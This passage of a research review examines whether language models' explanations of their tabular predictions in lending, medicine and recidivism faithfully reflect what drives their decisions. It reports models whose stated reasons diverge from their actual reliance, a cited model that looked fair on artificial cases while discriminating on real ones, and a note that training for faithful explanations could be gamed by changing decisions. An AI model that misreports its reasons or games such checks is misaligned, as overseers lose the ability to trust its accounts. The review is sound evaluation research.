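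The researchers asked the model whether each numerical feature's impact would be positive, negative or neutral. They then measured the direction by correlating the feature's values with its SHAP values over 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. Random guessing would agree with the measured direction about 33% of the time. The researchers also tried a version of the prompt that asked for a brief rationale. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

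| Model | ROC-AUC | Agreement, no rationale | Agreement, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |

These four models give little evidence on whether better predictors are more faithful. Gemma had the highest ROC-AUC and the highest agreement, but Llama had the lowest ROC-AUC and the second-highest agreement. The rank correlation is only 0.4, with or without the rationale, which means very little with four models. With a rationale, Gemma's stated direction matched for 27 of the 47 features and Llama's for 21, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

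The license task is the clearest exception to a link between accuracy and faithfulness. Llama's ROC-AUC was 0.439, worse than guessing, but without a rationale its stated directions matched its SHAP values for 9 of 15 features, more than any other model's. Gemma predicted best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.601, but matched on only five. On the loan task, however, the models ranked almost the same by ROC-AUC as by agreement with SHAP values in the rationale condition. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation is 0.45, which would not be statistically significant even if the results were independent.

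AlMarri and colleagues describe the improvement from asking for a rationale as consistent. Average agreement rose for all four models, but agreement fell in 4 of the 12 combinations. The answer format also put the direction before the rationale, so the models chose an answer before writing out their reasons.

Like Li and colleagues' ranking prompt, the question was about the task, not the model's own predictions. The word "positive" may also have caused confusion. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is bankruptcy, so a feature that makes bankruptcy less likely, such as high profits, should be labeled negative. A model that labeled profits positive because they are good for a company would count as unfaithful even if high profits made it less likely to predict bankruptcy.

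Two examples from the study fit this explanation. Qwen and Mistral each described the effect of the most important feature in their bankruptcy predictions as "positive", but its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. The researchers attribute such errors to associations with words in the feature names, such as "cash" and "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. A simpler check would be to ask the models whether a higher value makes bankruptcy more or less likely.

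Comparing directions also ignores effect size, so a feature that shifts every prediction by a tenth of a point counts as much as one that decides most cases. However, many disagreements involved the three features with the largest SHAP values.

### Comparison with a conventional credit model

Two months earlier, an overlapping team compared language models with LightGBM, a conventional program that combines many decision trees, in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025). They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans and again gave the language models no examples. The importance figures below come from SHAP values for 250 test loans.

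| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Importance of sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Importance of grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Importance of annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Importance of interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Importance of loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

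LightGBM predicted best, and combining it with Gemma lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.70. The researchers report a strong overlap between the models' most important features, but over the ten features for which they give figures, the rank correlation with LightGBM's feature importance is 0.00 for Gemma, 0.04 for Llama and −0.09 for Qwen.

Much of this disagreement arises because the lender's rating of each loan appears in two columns, a grade from A to G and a finer sub-grade from A1 to G5. LightGBM relied more on the sub-grade, while the language models relied more on the grade. Adding the two importances together is only an approximation, but it makes the lender's rating the most important feature for all four models and raises the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.55.

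Even perfect agreement with LightGBM would not make a language model faithful, because LightGBM's SHAP values describe only LightGBM's predictions. For example, LightGBM gave loans with higher interest rates a higher chance of repayment, and all three language models did the opposite. A language model that called high rates a bad sign would be describing its own predictions correctly while disagreeing with LightGBM, which was more accurate.

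The researchers compared the language models' statements with the models' own SHAP values, but discuss only two features in detail. For the sub-grade, the stated and measured directions agreed. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three language models stated that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values were positive at high ratios. Gemma was the most accurate of the three and the only one with this mismatch. One feature is little evidence against a link between accuracy and faithful reasoning, but the study provides no clear evidence for one either. Its loans come from the same public file as those in the December study, so Gemma's good result on loans there is not independent confirmation.

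### Kidney injury and SHAP values in the prompt

A clinical study seems to provide much stronger support. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost, another program that combines decision trees. Both had to predict acute kidney injury in 300 hospital patients, and Qwen also had to list its five most important features and state its confidence.

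The researchers varied the prompt in two ways. They added four labeled examples, or the five features that mattered most to XGBoost for the same patient (with their SHAP values and directions), or both. They measured disagreement between the two lists of features as

attribution disagreement = 1 − τ,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The score runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for reversed ones.

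| Prompt | Accuracy | Attribution disagreement | Same top feature | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 1.54 | 2.3% | 0.86 |
| With SHAP values | 52.0% | 0.88 | 37.7% | 0.86 |
| With examples | 68.3% | 1.40 | 1.0% | 0.94 |
| With examples and SHAP values | 75.3% | 0.38 | 82.0% | 0.94 |

Accuracy rose from 49% with the simplest prompt to 75.3% with the fullest, while disagreement fell from 1.54 to 0.38. The two intermediate prompts show that these changes had largely separate causes. Adding only the examples raised accuracy by 19 points but barely reduced disagreement, whereas the SHAP values alone cut disagreement by more than 40% but raised accuracy by just three points.

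Dasula and colleagues call the second result "shallow adoption", meaning that Qwen copied XGBoost's reasons but hardly changed its predictions. The published scores imply that Qwen predicted no injury for any of the 300 patients when it had only their data, and predicted an injury for about 13 of them (about 4%) after the researchers added the SHAP values. With the same change to the prompt, the share of patients for whom Qwen named XGBoost's top feature rose from 2.3% to 37.7%.

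Putting SHAP values in the prompt could raise agreement and accuracy without making Qwen more faithful. The values give Qwen the same ranking that the researchers later use to score agreement. Their directions also point toward XGBoost's prediction, which was correct for 82.3% of these patients. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage, but think Qwen did not simply copy XGBoost's output, because Qwen named the same top feature only 82% of the time and remained less accurate than XGBoost.

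Language models can copy a ranking of important features when they are given one. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rankings of the features that two conventional credit models had used. The only error in 3,000 outputs was one wrong feature name. Without the ranking, the language models had to work out the four most important features from the applicant's data, the credit model's prediction and the outcome. For an XGBoost model, they found between 10% and 23% of those four features on average, while picking four of the 24 features at random would find about 17%.

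The disagreement score would not measure faithfulness even if the prompt had contained no SHAP values, because it compares the features Qwen named with those XGBoost relied on, and the researchers did not measure what Qwen relied on. A model that decided every case by age could still score perfectly by listing XGBoost's features. Features missing from a list of five all get rank 6, so two lists with nothing in common score about 1.7 under the usual treatment of ties. The score of 1.54 therefore means that the lists shared few features, not that Qwen ranked the same features in reverse.

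Qwen's stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong predictions. It averaged 0.856 without examples in the prompt and about 0.937 with them, whether or not the prompt included SHAP values. Disagreement with XGBoost may be a better warning sign of error. The researchers trained a small program to predict when Qwen would be right, using measures of disagreement and both models' confidence. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence alone. Because XGBoost's confidence was one of the inputs, the disagreement measures may account for only part of this improvement.

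### Unrealistic cases and unstable values

Filling in missing features from background data mixes the values of different people. In the LendingClub table, this can produce a loan with grade A and sub-grade G4, which no lender would issue. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such cases, so its outputs on them may be irrelevant to real ones. They cite an experiment in which a model discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so its SHAP values made it look fair.

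The problem can arise without bad intentions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that two models can give the same answer to every real case but have different SHAP values when those cases cover only some of the possible combinations of features.

A researcher can avoid impossible cases by drawing the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant. But this can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. If race is correlated with prior convictions, a model that uses only prior convictions can get a nonzero Shapley value for race. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls this a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". A test of faithfulness must be true to the model, because it measures what the model uses, so some unrealistic cases are unavoidable. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026),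 analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that treats all missing features as independent, which produces even more impossible combinations.

The choice of background cases also affects Shapley values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a German Credit applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence. One run of SHAP gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main factors. Another run, with the same model and applicant but a different random sample, instead gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The researchers found that summarizing the background data as clusters, as in both financial studies above, made the values more stable but could move them far from those obtained with the full data.

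Language models add another source of variation, since the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that Shapley values may then no longer add up to the prediction, and restores this property by reusing the model's first answer to each prompt. Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only feature relevant to a decision has a value of zero.

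Some of the mismatches in the financial studies may therefore come from errors in the measured directions rather than in the models' statements. Random measurement errors would push agreement toward chance and hide part of any real link between accuracy and faithfulness.

### TabSHAP and predictions built from their factors

*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) presents a method for language models that read tables. The method deletes a whole entry, such as "age:50", from the prompt, so it never has to combine values from two people. It reads the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of asking the model to state it, and adds together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes".

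TabSHAP then measures how similar the probabilities are with and without the deleted entries:

similarity = 1 − JSD / ln 2,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that deleting late payments lowers the probability of default from 80% to 55%. The model's answer is still "default", so a count of changed decisions would miss the effect, but the similarity drops from 1 to 0.95. The method tries up to 800 combinations of features per case. A feature's importance is the average similarity for combinations that include it minus the average for those that don't. This approximates a Shapley value without using the exact formula.

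The researchers tested TabSHAP on a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that they had fine-tuned to predict income and heart disease. They deleted features in TabSHAP's order of importance and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. The probability fell faster than when they deleted features in random order or in order of importance from an XGBoost model. On the income data, the rank correlation between TabSHAP's ranking and XGBoost's was about 0.65, and the language model gave more weight than XGBoost did to features such as occupation and education. An auditor who used XGBoost's SHAP values as a stand-in for the language model's would have missed this difference.

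The deletion test favors TabSHAP somewhat, because TabSHAP also ranks features by deleting entries. The evidence covers one model and two datasets, and missing entries could bias the model in the way Nan and colleagues warn about. The similarity score also has no sign, so it can show that income mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. TabSHAP could therefore replace the removal ranking in a test like Li and colleagues', but not the SHAP directions in AlMarri and colleagues' test. Chaudhary and colleagues did not ask their model which features mattered, so their results do not show whether accurate models report their reasons truthfully.

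Nan and colleagues build the prediction from the Shapley values instead of relying on the model's own report. They start from a base rate, add the contributions of all the features on a log-odds scale, and convert the total to a probability. For an 82-year-old woman who smoked and had hypertension and heart disease, the contributions added up to 4.24, which with a base rate of 1% gave a 41% probability of stroke.

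With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.654 on a loan dataset, compared with 0.528 for the average of ten direct estimates. On income, heart disease and stroke, the two approaches differed by less than 0.03. The list of contributions is faithful to the final score by construction, even when some contributions are implausible. For example, a glucose level of 117 added more to one patient's score than a level of 224 added to another's, and a doctor could see this in the list and question it.

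## Tests in which the true factors are known

Feature removal and Shapley values only estimate what a model relied on, and errors in the estimate can make a truthful model look unfaithful. If faithfulness is measured as a correlation, and the errors in the estimate are unrelated to the errors in the model's statements, then

measured faithfulness = true faithfulness × correlation between estimated and true reliance.

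Suppose a model states exactly how much it relies on each factor, but an auditor's estimates of that reliance have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth. The measured faithfulness is then 0.5. A model whose statements have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth would get the same score from an auditor with perfect estimates, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the statements or the estimates are inaccurate.

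Researchers can avoid much of this problem by fixing in advance what a model's predictions depend on. They can retrain the model without a feature, so that it cannot use that feature, or train it to follow weights they have chosen. Knowing the rule behind the outcome is not enough, because a model that classifies the MONK-1 robots may not follow the rule that defines their classes.

### Explaining a classifier that has lost its main feature

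Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, started with three conventional classifiers, trained on Pima Diabetes, COMPAS and German Credit. They deleted the feature that mattered most to each classifier (glucose, number of prior crimes and loan amount, respectively) and retrained the classifier in the same way on the remaining columns. Someone who knows the field would expect the deleted features to matter, but the retrained classifiers cannot use them, so an explanation that attributes a retrained classifier's decision to prior crimes must be false.

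The researchers asked 12 questions about each classifier, such as which features were important or what change would reverse a decision, and compared six ways of answering. A "naive" language model, Qwen3-8B, answered from general knowledge without consulting the classifier. A dashboard displayed the output of standard explanation tools, and an older system, TalkToModel, matched each question to a suitable tool. Two other setups let Qwen3-8B call the tools itself, either freely or in a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers' own method, FAX, added a check to the fixed sequence. It split the draft answer into claims and tested them by changing the case and running the classifier again.

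Qwen3-8B also derived five predictions from each answer to score it. If the answer was that a high body mass index raised a patient's risk, for example, one prediction might be that lowering the index would lower the classifier's probability of diabetes. The researchers then made each change and ran the classifier. A prediction earned full credit if the probability moved in the right direction and half credit if it moved by less than one percentage point, so random explanations would score about 0.5. Each cell below gives the score for the original classifier, then for the retrained one.

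| Method | Diabetes | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive language model | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| Dashboard | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| TalkToModel | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Language model with tools, free use | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| Language model with tools, fixed steps | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
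| FAX | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

The naive model had the highest average score for the original classifiers, 0.74, although it did not use them. The classifiers had probably learned patterns that are also common knowledge, for example that people with more prior crimes reoffend more often. An accurate classifier tends to reflect real patterns in its field, so an explanation based on general knowledge will often fit it and can score as faithful even when the explainer has no information about that classifier.

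On COMPAS, the naive model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 after the deletion, while FAX's barely changed. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper's text gives the lower score as 0.54. The naive model also did worse on German Credit, but on diabetes it did better without glucose. Kim and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic rather than proof, because retraining changes more about a classifier than the missing feature. Each dataset had only 12 questions, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. The naive model's prompt also lacked the dataset description that most other methods received. This makes the comparison between methods less fair, but it can't explain the drop on COMPAS, because the description was missing before and after the deletion.

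The scoring rule is lenient toward the error that the deletion was meant to expose. The classifier doesn't use prior crimes, so editing that feature cannot change its output, and a prediction about it would get half credit, the same as a guess. A score below 0.5 would therefore have to come from wrong claims about the remaining features.

In all these tests, Qwen3-8B was explaining another system. The results show how strongly prior knowledge can shape an explanation, but not whether a language model can report what drove its own decisions.

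Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on a survival game, where general knowledge was less helpful. They trained three programs to play it. One was rewarded for finding diamonds, one was rewarded for collecting items, and one lost points for attacking monsters. Two programs could choose the same action in the same situation for different reasons. The naive explanations scored 0.14 for faithfulness, although Qwen3-32B, which wrote them, rated them 0.99 for fluency and 0.85 for informativeness. FAX scored 0.46 for faithfulness. In a separate comparison, asking the language model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it did not improve the score, while testing the claims against the program raised it from 0.18 to 0.40.

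### Explaining credit models whose calculations are known

For one of their two credit models, Geng and colleagues could calculate every feature's contribution exactly. The model was a logistic regression, which computes the probability of default *p* from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₄x₂₄.

Each *x* is one of the applicant's 24 features and each β is a fixed weight. A feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so if the weight for recent credit inquiries were 0.3, four inquiries would contribute 1.2. The researchers used Shapley values for the other model, XGBoost.

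They trained both models on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011 and tested the explanations on 500 loans, half of which the credit model had classified wrongly. Three language models received each applicant's features and predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most to the prediction. In a second version, the prompt also included two other applicants with the correct four features for each. The table shows the average share of the top four features that each language model found. Choosing at random would find 16.7% on average.

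| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

When given no examples, Claude named none of the regression's top four features for 381 of the 500 loans. Random choices would miss all four for about 228. Claude wasn't told how the regression worked, and the features it considered important in lending were evidently quite different from the regression's top features.

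Some of the mismatch may come from the reference ranking. The features include both the highest and the lowest FICO credit score, which differ by exactly four points for every applicant printed in the paper. A regression can divide the weight between two such columns almost arbitrarily, and both can end up among the top four features. An explanation that sensibly mentioned the credit score once would then miss one of those four features. This problem remains even when the model's calculations are known exactly.

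The examples helped a great deal with the regression, but they also revealed part of the answer. Together they named seven of the 24 features, and both included the loan's sub-grade. A language model could improve just by repeating those names, especially if the regression relied on similar features for every applicant. GPT-4-turbo also did better when asked for a longer list. When it ranked all 24 features without examples, its top five included 39% of the regression's top five, about twice the share it found when asked for only four.

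The language models copied the credit model's full ranking almost perfectly when they were given it, but the prompt had told them not to rearrange it using their knowledge of credit risk. Geng and colleagues did not test a deliberately shuffled ranking, which they suggest for future work. That test could show whether a language model given both the applicant's data and a wrong explanation would repeat the explanation.

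Without examples, the language models matched XGBoost better than they matched the regression. The researchers suggest this was partly because XGBoost predicted defaults better and its important features were closer to common ideas about credit risk. The same mechanism could have helped the naive model in Kim and colleagues' study. The evidence for it here is weak, because GPT-4-turbo's scores for the two credit models were nearly equal, and with examples both GPT-4-turbo and Claude matched the regression better.

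### Language models trained to follow chosen weights

A test of self-report requires the language model to make the decisions as well as explain them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adapted a method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), which fine-tuned language models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. Those models could then describe their attitude to risk, although no training example had described it.

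To get more detailed reports, Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They scaled the attribute values to a common range and multiplied each by its weight. The character preferred the option with the higher total.

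Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −30 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal on the other three attributes. The first condo has 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, so its total is 60 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.8 = 30. The second has 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 27, so Macbeth chooses the first. One would not guess from common sense that he dislikes high ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the models' weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights without making a choice, so the models couldn't work out the answer from their own decisions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other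 half.

The table gives Pearson correlations, which compare the weights themselves rather than their ranks.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The closest measure of accuracy in this study is how well the models' choices matched the target weights. Both models followed the weights well but reported them only moderately well. Their reports were still far better than guesses. The same reports from the original models, which had not learned the weights, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used.

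This design only reduces the measurement problem, because the researchers still had to estimate the weights in use from a limited number of choices. Even if GPT-4o had reported its target weights perfectly, it would have scored 0.84, not 1, so the score of 0.74 after training is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. It is also close to the best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people, about 0.80.

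The improvement carried over to preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. They introduced 100 new characters without giving the models any weights, so the models had to use their own ideas of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reported and used weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Practice at expressing preferences as numbers could account for some of this gain. The new tasks were also still choices between two options with five attributes, which is quite different from judging a loan applicant with 20 features.

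### Whether accurate reports require introspection

A model could correctly report how much weight it gives each factor without examining its own decision-making. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the models on choices might, as a side effect, have taught them to describe those choices. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but they also note that the models could be drawing on self-knowledge stored during fine-tuning.

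Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on something inside the model that could not be inferred from the input alone, and the model must represent its own internal states rather than just respond to them. They re-examined a different experiment, in which language models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well, so the experiment had not shown that the models had special access to their own internal states.

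As defined here, a stored description is faithful as long as it matches the features the model relies on, even if the model doesn't introspect to produce it. The description might become outdated if further training changes the model's decisions but not the description. A bank that updated its model on recent loans could then get explanations that fit the previous version.

### Good decisions with good and bad reports

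Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One of the original researchers took part, so the replication is not fully independent. All the models learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights they used and the target weights. They were much worse at reporting the weights they used. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reported and used weights ended up negatively correlated, and only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences.

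Before any fine-tuning, every model except the smallest was more faithful than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models were using common sense both to make their choices and to describe them. Common sense can't serve both purposes when the preferences are random. This helps explain why a model might describe its reasons well when it follows familiar rules of lending or medicine, but badly when it has learned an unusual pattern from a bank's data.

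With different training settings, the researchers followed a 32-billion-parameter model over time.

| Stage of training | Weights used and target weights | Reported weights and weights used |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both measures improved with training, so the more accurate of these two versions was also the more faithful. But the model learned most of the decision task long before it could report its preferences, and the smaller models never learned to report theirs, though they decided about as well. The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In a test of two Gemma 4 models, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, learned to report faithfully, and it did so without the same long delay.

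The clearest comparison involved 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new character. The two models in a pair had the same training data and settings, but one started from a faithful checkpoint and the other from an unfaithful one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models made good decisions, with a correlation of at least 0.9. In every pair, one model's reports had a correlation above 0.9 with the weights it used, and the other's had a correlation below 0.3. The result shows that a model can follow a rule very well and still misreport it, but it doesn't show how common such models are, because the researchers selected the pairs for this contrast.

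Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between the faithful and unfaithful models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they estimated how much each layer's newly trained weights contributed to decisions and to reports. In the faithful models, both depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reports also depended most on layer 38, but decisions depended most on layer 49. The researchers think a preference has to be stored early enough for the part of the model that produces the report to use it.

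An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this idea. The model could not report its preferences faithfully when the researchers trained all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports markedly better, and its decisions were still good. The model had to learn the same thing each time, so the improvement came from restricting where it could store the preferences.

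### Training reports separately from decisions

In Plunkett and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning, the examples contained reports but no choices, and the models' reports became more faithful. Reporting can therefore improve without further practice at deciding. However, the researchers compared the new reports with choices the models had made before this round, so the results do not show whether training on reports also changed the decisions.

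How far such training carries over probably depends on what the model has to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training language models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of a particular neuron. The skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

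*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor only when it affects the decision. The researchers add some text to a case and check whether the decision changes. For example, if adding a sentence about an applicant's recent move changes the decision from approval to rejection, a faithful explanation should mention the move. If the decision stays the same, the explanation should leave it out.

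This check doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct, so a lender could apply it to new applicants without waiting to see who repays. But the model produces both the decision and the explanation during training, so it could earn more reward either by explaining its decisions better or by changing them, for example by ignoring the move. A lender would therefore need to measure accuracy again after training the explanations.

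## Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

Every test so far required researchers to estimate what drives a model's predictions or to fix it in advance. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant and cites three late payments. A loan officer who believes the explanation would expect the model to accept a similar applicant with no late payments. If the model does accept that applicant, the explanation probably described something real about how it decides.

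The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. On average, the explanations of all 18 models helped predict the models' next answers. This is the strongest evidence that language models' explanations contain information about their behavior.

### From one case to the next

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Six have recorded outcomes: heart disease, Pima Diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and a synthetic table of employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas with no correct answer, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group of people or another.

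The tested model reads the first case and returns an answer, an explanation, a list of the most important factors and a confidence level. In about half the prompts, it explains before it answers. In the six tables with recorded outcomes, the second case is another row from the same table that differs in at most two features. Using real rows avoids describing people who could not exist. When the researchers tried an older method that edits one feature at a time, it turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

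Five other language models act as observers. Each one sees the first case with the tested model's answer and predicts how that model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The tested model then answers the second case, which shows whether the observers were right.

One pair concerned a saleswoman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job, a low salary and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would leave soon and gave her short tenure as the strongest reason. The second employee had a postgraduate education and had been there for three to five years, but was otherwise the same. After reading the explanation, all five observers predicted that GPT-5.2 would expect this employee to stay, and it did.

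The share of the tested model's answers that an observer predicts correctly can be called the hit rate, to keep it separate from the model's accuracy. The Normalized Simulatability Gain is then

NSG = (hit rate with explanations − hit rate without) / (1 − hit rate without).

If explanations raise the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The same six-point gain from 0.60 would give an NSG of only 15%, because the observer had more errors to correct. An NSG of 100% means that observers predict perfectly with explanations, and a negative value means that explanations mislead observers more often than they help.

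### Results for the 18 models

The table lists the models from most to least accurate. Accuracy is the average over the six datasets with recorded outcomes, at medium reasoning effort for the proprietary models. The hit rates and NSG cover all seven datasets and are averages over the five observers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate without explanations | Hit rate with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
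| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.8% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.3% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 61.5% | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.7% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
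| GPT-5 nano | 57.5% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.6% | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.1% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.3% | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.6% | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 49.8% | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 48.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.2% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |

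NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' errors. It varied more between datasets, from an average of 42.8% on Pima Diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models had negative values. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its choices better without reading its reasons.

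Mayne and colleagues conclude that larger models give more useful explanations only up to a modest level of capability. NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen 3 family. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models and then leveled off. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5. However, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which used a different measure on 75 models, found that faithfulness increased with size.

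Raising the reasoning effort improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's NSG slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's. The researchers could read the Qwen models' full reasoning, but it helped observers less than the short explanations the models wrote for the user. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the relevant factors harder to find.

The researchers also tested Olmo 3 models saved at different stages of training. NSG stayed flat or fell during pretraining, when a model gets most of its knowledge of the world from large amounts of text. It generally rose in the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This suggests that learning more about medicine or lending does not by itself make a model's explanations more informative, although the evidence comes from only one family of models.

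### Whether more accurate models have a higher NSG

Mayne and colleagues published accuracy and NSG separately and did not make the relationship between the two a main result. The calculations in this part are original to this report and use the published figures.

Over all 18 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and NSG is 0.09, close to zero. The three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters were inaccurate and explained their answers poorly, and they account for the small positive correlation. Without them, the correlation is −0.51, just short of statistical significance. Among the eight proprietary models, it is −0.16. Using the plain gain in hit rate instead of NSG gives a correlation of 0.00 for all 18 models, so the result does not depend on how the formula adjusts for the starting rate.

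A less accurate model can have a higher NSG than a more accurate one. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose from 29.2% to 35.6% between the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter model, while accuracy fell from 62.3% to 55.1%. Gemma 3 27B was wrong about half the time, yet its explanations corrected a larger share of the observers' errors than did those of Gemini 3 Pro, which tied for the highest accuracy.

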